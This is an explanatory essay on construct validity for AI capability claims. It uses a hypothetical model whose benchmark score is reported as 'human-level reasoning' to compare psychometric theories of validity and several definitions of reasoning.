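# Construct validity for AI capability claims: what "human-level reasoning" means and how to test it

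## From a test score to a claim about ability

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a test score as a measure of an abstract quality, such as reasoning or anxiety. Psychologists and educational testers developed the idea because they cannot observe such qualities directly and must infer them from people's answers. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same problem. Developers test their systems on sets of questions and publish the scores, which companies, journalists and governments then describe as abilities. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens these question sets to standardised tests and notes that their makers say they measure anything from expertise in one field to "general intelligence".

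### Models, systems and agents

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in response to text. Most users never use a model on its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI system" for one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. It uses "AI agent" for an AI that plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or using the web, with little or no human oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds no widely accepted definition of "AI agent" and builds on earlier work that treats agency as a matter of degree, with five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time.

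Testers need to identify the test setup as well as the model, because both affect the score. The setup, which engineers also call the harness, is the instructions, tools, number of attempts and surrounding software that a system has during a test. A model with a calculator and five attempts at each question may well outscore the same model with neither. Casper and colleagues therefore want evaluation reports to record the version of the system, the exact task, how the testers drew out the system's performance and the criteria for success.

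### Benchmarks, constructs and capabilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the responses. People use benchmarks to compare AI systems. The scoring rule marks each response and combines the marks into a score. Computer scientists often call this rule the metric, which *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines as the mechanism for determining how far a model's outputs succeed or fail. The rule may simply compare each response with an answer key, character by character. For essays or computer programs, it may involve human judges or a second language model that grades the first model's responses.

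The *Assessment Glossary* from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) in the United States defines a construct as the concept or characteristic that a test's designers intend it to measure. Lumen Learning's *Foundational Concepts*, a textbook chapter on testing, gives love as an example. Most people have experienced love and would say it exists, yet no single thought or act is love. Similarly, no single act expresses intelligence. Calling a quality a construct therefore doesn't imply that it is unreal. People name such a quality because many observable things seem to go together, and testers can measure it only through those things.

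A capability is something a system can do under stated conditions, which makes it a more modest idea than a construct such as reasoning. For example, "solves nine in ten three-step arithmetic problems, in English, without tools" describes a capability. A capability also differs from a performance, which is what the system did on one occasion. A single success shows that the system could do the task that time, perhaps by luck. A single failure shows even less, since the system might have succeeded with different instructions or on a second attempt. Casper and colleagues observe that people often discover unexpected capabilities and limitations only after a system is in use.

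An operational definition connects a construct to a test by stating the procedure and scoring rule that a tester will use to measure the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and an answer counts as right if it exactly matches the key. Someone could accept every detail of that procedure and still doubt that it captures mathematical reasoning, because defining a procedure doesn't establish that it measures the construct.

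### System S and its headline

Suppose a company tests a language model, S, on a benchmark of 500 short reasoning problems. S gets one attempt at each problem, without tools, and answers 460 correctly, a score of 92%. A group of people averaged 84% on the same problems. A newspaper reports the result under the headline "S reasons at human level".

S, its benchmark and its headline are inventions, but the inference is a common one. It takes five steps:

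1. The scoring rule marked these answers correctly.
2. S would do as well on similar items.
3. The items measure reasoning.
4. The people who took the test stand for humans.
5. The result holds outside the test.

Only the first concerns what happened during the test, and even that can be wrong. The answer key may contain mistakes. An exact-match rule may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2", which would make S look worse than it is, while a lenient grader may accept a confident answer that contains an error. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks that test agents: a score of 82% does not show that an agent has 82% of the intended capability if nobody has assessed how raw scores convert to capability. Some of those benchmarks use a fixed computer rule, which removes disagreement between graders, but the rule may still reward the wrong thing.

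Extending a test score to similar items means generalizing from a sample to a larger set. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark's items as, in effect, a sample of all the items its makers could have written. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two quantities that a single percentage can represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions, and it is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a somewhat different score.

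That uncertainty is easy to calculate for S if the makers drew their 500 items at random from a large pool. The standard error of a proportion *p* over *n* items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.92 and *n* = 500 it is about 0.012, so a 95% confidence interval for S's accuracy on the whole pool runs from roughly 89.6% to 94.4%. If the makers used whatever items were available, the formula still produces an interval, but it is no longer a reliable estimate of accuracy on the wider set. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam without calculators, whose writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on it is weak evidence of success with awkward numbers. The inference from the test items to the wider pool also fails if S's training data included the items or their answers, which researchers call contamination. S might then score 92% on these items and far less on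 new ones.

Even a score that held up on thousands of fresh items would not show which ability produced it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that several descriptions of an ability can fit the same set of scored answers and differ on everything else. S may reason. It may be good at short puzzles that supply all the necessary information and have one right answer. Or it may recognise types of puzzle common in its training data and apply the usual solution to each. All of these descriptions fit 460 correct answers, and more items of the same type may not help distinguish them.

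A test can mismeasure reasoning in at least two ways. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test leaves out important parts of the construct, as when every item calls for deduction from stated premises and none requires weighing uncertain evidence. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores differ because of something other than the construct. For example, vocabulary will affect scores if the puzzles use rare words, and so will skill at following formatting instructions if the answer format is intricate.

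"Human level" depends on who the people were and how they worked. An average of 84% from tired volunteers who earned a flat fee for finishing quickly is a different standard from 84% among professional logicians. NCME distinguishes norms, which usually describe a group chosen to represent a larger reference population, from "user norms", which describe whoever happened to take the test, such as self-selected participants. A human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test, may be either type. The average also hides the spread within the group. Some members may have solved all 500 problems and others half, and it is unclear from the headline which of them S has matched. The same vagueness affects larger claims. Casper and colleagues, for example, define artificial general intelligence as AI that can do most cognitive work "as well as humans", which leaves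 open which humans, and how well they must be doing it.

The last step is to generalize from the test result to performance outside the test. Problems at work often come with missing or irrelevant information, and part of the job is to notice that there is a problem. S could be excellent at the benchmark's puzzles, and its way of solving them could even count as reasoning, yet it could lose track of a task that lasts a week. It could also do better at work than on the test if its users give it tools and time that the test didn't allow.

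Evidence for each step does not automatically add up to evidence for the headline. Reynolds puts the principle in symbols. Let Warr(*C*) mean that an inference *C* has enough support for its intended use, and let *C*₂ ∘ *C*₁ mean making the inference *C*₁ and then *C*₂ from its conclusion. Then

Warr(*C*₁) ∧ Warr(*C*₂) ⇏ Warr(*C*₂ ∘ *C*₁).

Two inferences can each have good support while the longer inference that joins them has none. Suppose the company writes new puzzles and S again scores about 92%, and a bank tries out a product that combines S with a search tool and human checkers and finds fewer errors in its loan files. Both findings may be sound, but the bank tested the whole product on loan files rather than S alone on puzzles, so its finding would stand even if the puzzle score were worthless. The bank has good grounds for using the product on its loan files, but neither study has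 shown that S's performance on puzzles carries over to other work.

A low score needs the same scrutiny. If S had scored 60%, the headline "S cannot reason" would also have been justified only if the marking was correct, the items were representative and the test measured reasoning. In addition, the test setup would have had to give S a fair chance to show what it could do. A system can fail a reasoning item because it misread the required format, just as a capable person can fail an exam because it is written in a foreign language.

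### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity concerns whether the result means what its users take it to mean. NCME defines it as the degree to which theory and the evidence gathered so far support a specific interpretation of the scores for a specific purpose.

Consider a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high. Someone who weighs 70 kilograms steps on it ten times and reads 72 every time. The scale is perfectly reliable, and anyone who takes the reading for their weight will be wrong every time. Write each reading as

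reading = true weight + *b* + *e*,

where *b* is a constant error, here two kilograms, and *e* is a random error that varies from one weighing to the next. Repeating the measurement reveals the size of *e*, and averaging many readings shrinks its effect. No amount of repetition on the same scale reveals *b*. NCME calls an error of this type systematic: it consistently raises or lowers the scores of all test takers, or of some group of them, for reasons unrelated to the construct.

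The constant error matters less for some uses than for others. If two people weigh themselves on the faulty scale, the difference between their readings is correct, because the two extra kilograms cancel. The error matters if one of them has to meet a fixed weight limit, or if they use different scales. Comparing S with the human group may be like using different scales. If the instructions suited the people but confused S, or if S had seen the items before and the people had not, the two scores contain different errors, and the gap of eight percentage points combines those errors with any difference in ability.

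The comparison with a scale has limits. The owner of a scale can check it with a weight of known mass, but testers have no equivalent standard for reasoning. Even an inaccurate scale measures weight, whereas a reasoning test may mostly measure something else, such as memory for published puzzles. Testers therefore have to argue for a test's validity from indirect evidence, and they disagree about what that evidence should be.

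Engineers also call a system "reliable" when it does its job dependably. A test can be reliable, in the sense of giving consistent results, while showing that the system succeeds only half the time.

### Why the wording matters

People read a word like "reasons" as if it described a person. A colleague who scores 92% on a reasoning test can probably also follow the argument in a contract and say when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. Readers rarely make this inference consciously, and it is often fair for a colleague because we have long experience of which human abilities occur together. Somebody has to check whether the same abilities occur together in S.

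The industry's vocabulary encourages this habit. Developers use the term "reasoning models" for language models that generate a long series of intermediate steps before a final answer. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses the term but adds a caveat in a footnote, which headlines and sales material seldom include. According to the footnote, "reasoning" and "think" describe observable changes in how the models process information, and do not imply that the models are conscious or have human-like cognition.

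Regulators and developers act on such descriptions. According to Casper and colleagues, existing regulations and company commitments require risk assessments, which help determine whether systems costing billions of dollars may go into use. Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmarks, warn that weak links between a test's tasks and what it is supposed to measure can leave policy without sound evidence. An authority may trust a system with work it cannot do if the system's ability is overstated, or overlook a danger if that ability is understated.

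Buyers face a similar problem when a claim about ability rests on a product's design instead of a test score. Reynolds cites companies that advertised their AI legal research tools as free of hallucinations, which are invented or false statements that a system presents as fact. The companies based this claim on the tools' retrieval of legal documents before answering. When researchers later tested such tools, they found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. A lawyer who believed the advertisement would have had little reason to check the answers.

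## Three accounts of what makes a test valid

To decide whether S's 460 correct answers are evidence of reasoning, testers need a view of what makes a test valid. Psychologists have defended three main views since giving up an older one, operationalism. The three views require different evidence, so a benchmark could be valid under one and invalid under another.

### Operationalism

Operationalism is the doctrine that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. Borsboom (2003), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, traces it to Bridgman's work of 1927 and illustrates it with intelligence. For an operationalist, "intelligence" is only a name for the steps that lead to a score on, say, the Stanford-Binet test. The doctrine was the philosophical basis for behaviourism, which confined psychology to observable behaviour.

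Under operationalism, "reasoning" just means whatever the 500 puzzles measure, so validity is trivial: S's score measures reasoning by definition. A second set of puzzles would define a second concept. The headline "S reasons at human level" would mean only that S did as well as some people on the first set, but few readers would understand it that way.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained why psychologists were unwilling to work like this. A researcher could define an animal's hunger as the time since it last ate, but one who thinks of hunger as the body's need for food will reject that definition because it ignores how much energy the animal has used since then. This objection makes sense only if "hunger" already means more than the time since the last meal.

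Cronbach and Meehl also had a practical reason. A counsellor who gives a client an anxiety test has to predict how the client will behave in situations that no researcher has compared with the test. The test's past correlations don't cover those situations, but general knowledge about anxiety might. Some operationalists proposed treating two tests as the same test if they predicted the same things. Cronbach and Meehl replied that this is accurate only if the tests agree so closely that neither has any consistent variation that the other lacks.

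Psychologists kept operational definitions when they dropped operationalism, but they could now ask whether a procedure captures what the word means.

### Cronbach and Meehl: a network of predictions

The simplest way to check a test is to compare it with a trusted standard, which psychologists call a criterion. Many constructs have no such standard. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. A researcher could check a new test of rigidity against the psychiatrist's ratings, but the ratings may be no better than the test.

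Their alternative was the nomological network (from the Greek *nomos*, "law"), the set of laws that connect a construct with other constructs and with things people can observe. The laws may be statistical, such as "anxious people tend to sweat more under threat". A construct is scientifically acceptable only if at least some of its laws involve observations. On this account, explaining what anxiety is means stating the laws in which it occurs. Researchers validate an anxiety test by deriving predictions from those laws and checking whether the test scores match them.

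Cronbach and Meehl work through an imaginary test, X, using mostly correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam, so it could measure either proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies help to separate the two. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of one another's tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class, career aims and values are negligible, which counts against ambition. The anxiety interpretation survives because a theory of anxiety can account for the correlations found and does not predict any with class, career aims or values.

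They also recommend evidence other than correlations. A scale of attitudes to the church should separate churchgoers from other people, but not perfectly, because attendance and attitude are different things. Observers can watch how people work through a test. If many errors on a mathematics test come from misreading the questions, a low score does not reliably indicate poor mathematics. If coaching raises pupils' scores and also improves their schoolwork, the test measures something real about their intellectual functioning, but if it raises only the scores, the test has poor validity as a measure of that functioning.

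Validity in this account is a matter of degree, and Cronbach and Meehl show how to put rough bounds on it. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. Suppose a theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity, and at most 84% reflects it. If the same test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, a tentative lower bound on that share is 0.60² = 36%. The lower bound is tentative because the test and the laboratory task may overlap in something other than creativity.

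A correlation needs many test-takers, so S's makers could not validate their benchmark this way with S alone. They would have to write down their predictions, then run the benchmark and other tests on a large number of models. Puzzle scores should correlate much more strongly with scores on independently written tests of deduction than with vocabulary scores. If puzzle scores correlated 0.70 with a vocabulary test, and the makers' theory treated vocabulary as separate from reasoning, about half of the benchmark's reliable variance would be irrelevant. The makers could get other evidence from S itself by studying its errors, or by training it on similar puzzles and checking whether it also improved at other types of reasoning tasks.

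When a theory predicts that two tests will agree and they don't, Cronbach and Meehl point out, the fault may lie in either test or in the theory of the construct. People must also accept the same network before they can agree that a test is valid. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean only open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid may convince the first that it is invalid. Similarly, S's makers could validate their puzzles against a theory of reasoning that covers only deduction, but a reader who also expects a good reasoner to weigh uncertain evidence would have no reason to accept the result.

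### Messick and Kane: an argument from scores to uses

Samuel Messick applied validity to the conclusions people draw from a test rather than to the test itself. Borsboom quotes Messick's 1989 definition of validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on scores. In *Evaluating test validity*, Shepard (2016) quotes the main American professional guide, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, whose definition is much like NCME's. On this account, a test can be valid only for a particular interpretation of its scores, and may be invalid for another.

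The 2014 edition of the *Standards* lists five sources of validity evidence: the test's content, the processes people use to reach their answers, the test's internal structure, the relations between its scores and other variables, and the consequences of testing. Cronbach and Meehl had recommended studies of process, internal structure and relations with other measures almost sixty years earlier. Including consequences is the larger change, because they concern what happens to people after someone acts on a score.

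*Reliability and Validity* (2018) gives two reasons why testers became dissatisfied with the older definition, that a valid test measures what it is supposed to measure. Constructs in social science are often too hard to define precisely, so nobody can check directly whether a test measures them. The definition also leaves out the test's purpose. The book's example is a test that judges extroversion by how loudly a person speaks. An employer who used it to pick telemarketers would probably choose badly.

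Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this outlook into a method. The tester writes out the argument that leads from people's responses to the proposed interpretation or use, stating every inference and assumption. To validate the interpretation or use, the tester then checks whether the argument is coherent and complete and whether its steps are plausible. The argument typically has four links: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. If an insurance company read about S and wanted to let it reject claims without human review, the company would need support for each link.

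| Link | Inference about S | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | S's responses deserve a mark of 92% | Experts check the answer key, and independent graders agree on the marks |
| Generalisation | S would score about 92% on other puzzles of the same type | S takes new puzzles drawn from the same pool |
| Extrapolation | S reasons well about insurance claims | S's puzzle score is compared with its accuracy on real claims of known outcome |
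| Decision | The company should let S reject claims alone | The company compares the costs of S's errors with those of its present staff |

Even if the first three links held, the decision could still be bad. S might reason about claims as well as the staff do, yet the few customers it wrongly refused might have nobody to appeal to. Kane holds that bad consequences can make a use of scores unacceptable, and that support for an interpretation does not by itself justify a use that rests on it. Rejecting the use does not necessarily undermine the interpretation either, so the company could keep S away from customers and still believe that it reasons well.

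Computer scientists have begun to adapt the method to AI. The fullest attempt is *Measurement to Meaning* by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025). It applies one validity framework to several benchmarks and the claims people have made from them, according to *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026). Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, classes *Measurement to Meaning* with the argument-based work but notes that it brings in nomological networks to deal with complex constructs. An evaluator using this method on S would begin with the exact claim and ask which inferences it needs. "S solves puzzles of this type" needs only scoring and generalisation. The newspaper's headline needs all five steps set out earlier, and a theory of reasoning to support the claim that the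 puzzles measure it. The evaluator could then either collect the missing evidence or narrow the claim to what the existing evidence supports.

That choice is the method's main practical strength, because it gives a developer with limited evidence something accurate to publish. The method's weakness is in the extrapolation link, where an evaluator can check whether success on puzzles correlates with success on insurance claims without saying what reasoning is. Freiesleben objects that the argument-based account gives researchers little help in defining it, and points out that Kane himself thought inferences about theoretical constructs usually need the support of a nomological network.

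### Borsboom: the attribute has to cause the scores

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) returned to the older definition and made it stricter. The paper argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the results. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand and climb the tube.

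In his dissertation, which draws on the same work, Borsboom says he can't see how "this test measures the attitude towards nuclear energy" and "attitudes do not exist" could both be true. Yet someone who defines validity purely as a match between predicted and observed correlations could accept both, since the match does not depend on whether attitudes are real. He also separates validity, which is a property of a test, from validation, which is the work of finding out whether the test has that property. Validation may be long and uncertain, but validity is simple, and a test either has it or lacks it. How precisely the test measures the attribute is a separate question.

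Borsboom's first objection to the network account concerns meaning. Suppose a theory holds that intelligence goes with more general knowledge and less crime, and an IQ test correlates 0.5 with a knowledge test and −0.4 with months spent in prison. These results match the theory's predictions, but they would fit many other attributes equally well, perhaps including years of schooling. Psychological theories are too loose to single out one attribute by its relations, and Borsboom calls them "nomological sketchwork".

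The second part is that a correlation does not show what an instrument measures. Readings of the loudness of thunder would probably correlate perfectly with the intensity of the lightning, but the instrument would still be measuring sound. Measurement also requires the attribute to affect the score, and a correlation does not show the direction of an effect. Borsboom and his co-authors therefore want validation research to stop concentrating on the attribute's relations with other attributes and to study the processes by which it affects test results.

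For S, this means showing that differences in reasoning ability produce differences in puzzle scores. A single score from one system can't show this, so researchers would have to compare S with other models or alter S and test it again. They would also have to rule out other causes, such as memory of published puzzles. The benchmark might be valid for people but not for S. Suppose reasoning ability explains why some people score 95% and others 60%, but exposure to similar puzzles explains why S outscores other models. Then the gap between S and the human group would not measure a difference in reasoning ability, because their scores reflect different things.

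The causal standard works well for narrow tests but is hard to meet for broad traits, even in people. Someone who has to remember a string of digits while counting backwards plainly relies on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. It is much harder to say how general intelligence causes a person to know who wrote a certain poem. Borsboom later conceded that he had been unable to give a believable causal account of traits that broad.

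### Whether interpretability research can supply the causes

Researchers can inspect and change the inside of a language model far more freely than a human brain. Interpretability research uses this access to work out how a model's computations produce its outputs, and in principle it could provide the evidence Borsboom wants. Researchers would identify a mechanism in S that they had reason to call reasoning, weaken it, and see whether S's scores fell on new puzzles of many types while its spelling and recall of facts stayed the same. They would then check whether differences in that mechanism between models explained differences in their scores.

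Freiesleben reviewed the evidence in March 2026 and found it fragmentary. The mechanisms researchers had isolated were mainly for narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, or addition. He does not think they support realism about a capability as broad as reasoning, and would want reliable mappings from internal structures to the behaviour associated with that capability.

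Such a mapping could leave open whether S reasons, as a comparison with addition shows. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that language models add numbers using trigonometry rather than the method children learn at school. Most people would still agree that the models add, because arithmetic has a clear standard of correctness that does not depend on the method. Reasoning has no equally clear standard. If researchers found that S solved its puzzles by a similarly unfamiliar method, they would know what caused its scores but would still have to argue that the cause was reasoning. If they found a separate mechanism for each type of puzzle, they might conclude that S has no single attribute for the benchmark to measure. Either way, they would need a prior account of which behaviour counts as reasoning, and interpretability research does not provide one.

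### Freiesleben's case for the network

Freiesleben concludes that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. He argues that a benchmark that uses the word "reasoning" needs an explanation of what it means, because people read the word as if it described a person. In his view, the causal account requires more than anyone can currently show about a language model, and the argument-based account doesn't define the construct fully enough. He argues that the network of relations in Cronbach and Meehl's account can give the construct a meaning without assuming that it exists inside the model.

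A defender of the causal account could accept the premise about missing evidence but conclude that if nobody can show that the attribute exists, people should stop claiming to measure it in models. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because words for capabilities help people describe, predict and evaluate what models do. That reply is reasonable for a word that does help with prediction. But it is disputed whether "reasoning" does so for S, and a developer can't settle the dispute by pointing out that such words are useful in general.

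The defender could instead say that the capability is the behaviour itself, so that S's reasoning is its performance on reasoning tasks. Freiesleben answers that one behaviour does not generally cause another. S's success on syllogisms may correlate with its success on planning problems without causing it. Without the causal claim, only a pattern of associations remains, which is what the network account describes.

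Borsboom objects that psychological networks are too sparse to fix a term's meaning. Freiesleben replies that they are sparse for a practical reason, since psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests, but a researcher can easily run a model on one more benchmark. He also cites research on language models as a sign that relations between terms can often determine their meaning. His first argument is stronger. Evidence about how words relate to each other in text may clarify what people mean by "reasoning", but it does not show how S's abilities relate to each other. More benchmarks would help with that, provided their makers had predicted the results.

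Borsboom's other objection, that correlations are never enough "no matter what their size", is harder to answer. Freiesleben grants that agreement between theory and data does not prove a causal link. But he argues that real causes would produce systematic correlations, so the absence of the expected correlations counts against a benchmark's validity on either account. If there are no such causes, the agreement still gives people some justification for using psychological vocabulary about models.

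The defence works better for rejecting benchmarks than for accepting them. Even so, a weak correlation does not always justify rejection. Cronbach and Meehl describe two tests of one construct that correlate weakly because a second attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. Positive correlations are even weaker grounds for acceptance. If models with more training do better at nearly everything, their scores on unrelated tests will rise together, and a network that predicts only positive correlations will pass easily. Predictions of weak or absent correlations are a stricter test. Freiesleben includes some, such as the prediction that reasoning scores should be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores.

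His procedure has four stages. Researchers first write down the network, then build and check a benchmark for each narrow task in it, such as continuing a number sequence. Next they combine the task scores into a score for reasoning and check whether its correlations match their predictions. Finally they resolve any conflicts by revising the benchmarks or the network. He proposes starting with a network from human psychology, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of cognitive abilities, so that "reasoning" keeps roughly its everyday meaning.

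Sühr and colleagues doubt that anyone can borrow from human psychology so directly. They write that a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists built their tests around how abilities vary together in people, and those patterns may not hold in models. Freiesleben accepts the risk and expects that a network for models may eventually look different. He mentions studies that suggest language models can score very high on reasoning but very low on working memory, which are correlated in people.

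If S showed that profile, its makers could blame the working-memory test, blame the puzzles, or decide that reasoning in models does not depend on working memory as it does in people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* recommends that researchers evaluate the theory of a construct as they would any scientific theory, and validate the test separately. But the makers can't keep revising indefinitely. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a tester who keeps getting negative results can't go on claiming to measure the construct, because the results show that its definition is too loose to test. And if S's makers save their claim by changing the network, they have changed what they mean by "reasoning", and the newspaper would need to tell its readers.

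## What "reasoning" can mean

The makers of S can't predict how reasoning relates to other abilities, or look for its causes, until they have settled what the word means. People use it in at least four ways:

- By result: a system reasons if it solves problems of a stated kind at a stated rate.
- By process: a system reasons if it reaches its conclusions through valid or well-supported steps.
- By novelty: a system reasons if it copes with problems unlike those it has already met.
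- By human ability: a system reasons if it has fluid reasoning, an ability that psychologists identify partly by how it relates to people's other mental abilities.

Judged by its results, S reasons if the stated kind of problem is short puzzles like those in its benchmark. Its 460 correct answers are not enough to answer the other three questions.

### Results and processes

Judging machines by results has a long history in AI. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, traces the approach to Marvin Minsky, who in 1968 defined AI as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. On this view, it doesn't matter how the machine does the task.

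The definition by process requires a standard for good steps. In deduction, a step is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. In other types of reasoning, the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, as when a doctor infers an infection from a fever and a rash. The steps don't have to be the ones a person would take. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" performance, which matches people's accuracy, from "human-like" performance, which also matches their errors and uncertainty. A system that solved mathematics problems correctly by completely unfamiliar methods could be human-level without being human-like. If its steps were valid, it would still meet the process definition of reasoning.

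Google DeepMind's definition of reasoning covers both results and process. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal for comparing AI systems with people, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) define reasoning as the ability to draw valid conclusions and make inferences by applying logical principles. They write that their scheme concerns what a system can accomplish, not how. But they add that "automatic pattern matching" would not typically count as reasoning, which makes the definition depend on how a system reaches its answers. If one system applies logical principles and another matches patterns, and both give the same answers, an evaluator who sees only the answers can't tell which one meets the definition. The evaluator could use problems too unfamiliar for pattern matching to solve, but that would test the ability to handle novel problems.

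### Novelty and Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a stated range of tasks. The definition accounts for the system's prior knowledge, how much practice it had, and how far the new problems differ from the practice. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and both reach 80% on an unfamiliar type of puzzle, but one needed ten practice puzzles and the other ten thousand. They are equally skilled, but by this definition the first is more intelligent over that range of tasks.

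Chollet formalises this by separating an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. During training, the system repeatedly produces a program, receives feedback on its responses and updates itself. During evaluation, the final program responds to new situations without the system. For a network trained to play one game, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. A high score in the game measures the network's skill, but it is weak evidence of the algorithm's intelligence unless the evaluator also knows how much data and built-in knowledge the algorithm used.

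A developer can raise a system's skill at a task by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. Chollet describes a program that stores situations with suitable responses and meets each new situation with the response stored for the most similar one. Given unlimited examples, it could master any video game. More examples would raise its score without helping it handle situations unlike those it has stored.

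S's 92% is likewise a measure of skill. To apply Chollet's definition, S's makers would have to find out what S had already learned about such puzzles, then measure how much practice it needed to master an unfamiliar type. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles, for such comparisons.

Chollet does not present his definition as the "one true" account of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts such efficiency as one manifestation of it. The definition fits reasoning even less well. A judge who has heard a thousand similar cases may still reason carefully through the next one, even though little about it is new.

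### Fluid reasoning in Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

Psychologists give many people many tests and look for groups of tests on which scores tend to rise and fall together. Factor analysis, the statistical method they use, represents each group by a single dimension, or factor. Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory organises the results into three levels, which Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, describe as follows:

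- The lowest level has more than 70 narrow abilities, such as induction, which is finding the rule behind a set of examples.
- The middle level has 17 broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, short-term working memory and processing speed.
- The top level has the general factor, *g*, a single dimension that accounts for much of the agreement among all the tests.

Niileksela and colleagues define fluid reasoning as the ability to solve novel problems without relying on previously learned information, habits or schemas. *Intelligence across humans and machines* divides fluid reasoning into the narrow abilities of induction, general sequential reasoning (in effect, deduction) and quantitative reasoning.

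The description resembles the definition by novelty, but CHC theory adds predictions about how fluid reasoning relates to other abilities. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, analysed the scores of 1,618 people aged 14 to 19 on 46 tests. In one version of the analysis, fluid reasoning had a loading of 0.83 on the general factor, *g*. A loading of 1 would have made the two statistically indistinguishable, so fluid reasoning is closely related to *g* but not the same thing. It isn't uniquely close either, because knowledge gained through education and culture had a slightly higher loading of 0.89.

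Cattell, Horn and Carroll disagreed about *g*, the top level of the hierarchy. Horn thought it was only a statistical abstraction. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological, but admitted that it might be a mathematical artefact. Cattell preferred several general capacities to one. McGrew recounts that a test author brokered the joint name in 1999 for convenience, and that both Horn and Carroll came to dislike it because it implied that they agreed. McGrew now recommends the plural, CHC "theories".

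All three were describing people, and S could fit the verbal definition of fluid reasoning without showing the human pattern of abilities. Even in people, Carroll was much more cautious about inferring a shared process from correlated test scores than about inferring different processes from uncorrelated ones.

### Five hard cases

The differences between these definitions are clearest in the case of an imaginary machine. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a team of programmers listing every hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. The list is enormous but finite. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person's next sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

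Block imagines a machine whose programmers have stored a sensible reply to anything it might be asked, including a request to solve a logic puzzle. He says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

The table applies the four definitions to Block's machine and four other cases. Each verdict covers only the performance described, so a student who recites a proof from memory may still reason well about something else.

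| Case | By result | By process | By novelty | By human ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pocket calculator does sums | Yes | Yes, if following fixed rules is enough | No | No |
| A chess engine searches for a good move | Yes, in chess | Yes, if following fixed rules is enough | New positions, but not new games | No |
| Block's machine looks up a reply | Yes | No | No | No, though its test scores might suggest otherwise |
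| A student recites memorised proofs | Yes, for those theorems | No | No | No |
| A model answers correctly but writes faulty steps | Yes | Unclear | Depends on the problems | Unclear |

Burnell and colleagues include basic arithmetic under "mathematical reasoning", so a calculator would earn some credit under their definition. Anyone who finds that absurd probably thinks a reasoner must choose or understand its steps, and would have to add that requirement to the definition by process. The requirement might also exclude a chess engine that follows a fixed search procedure. Chollet points out that people use planning and other general abilities to play chess, but a program can play it without them.

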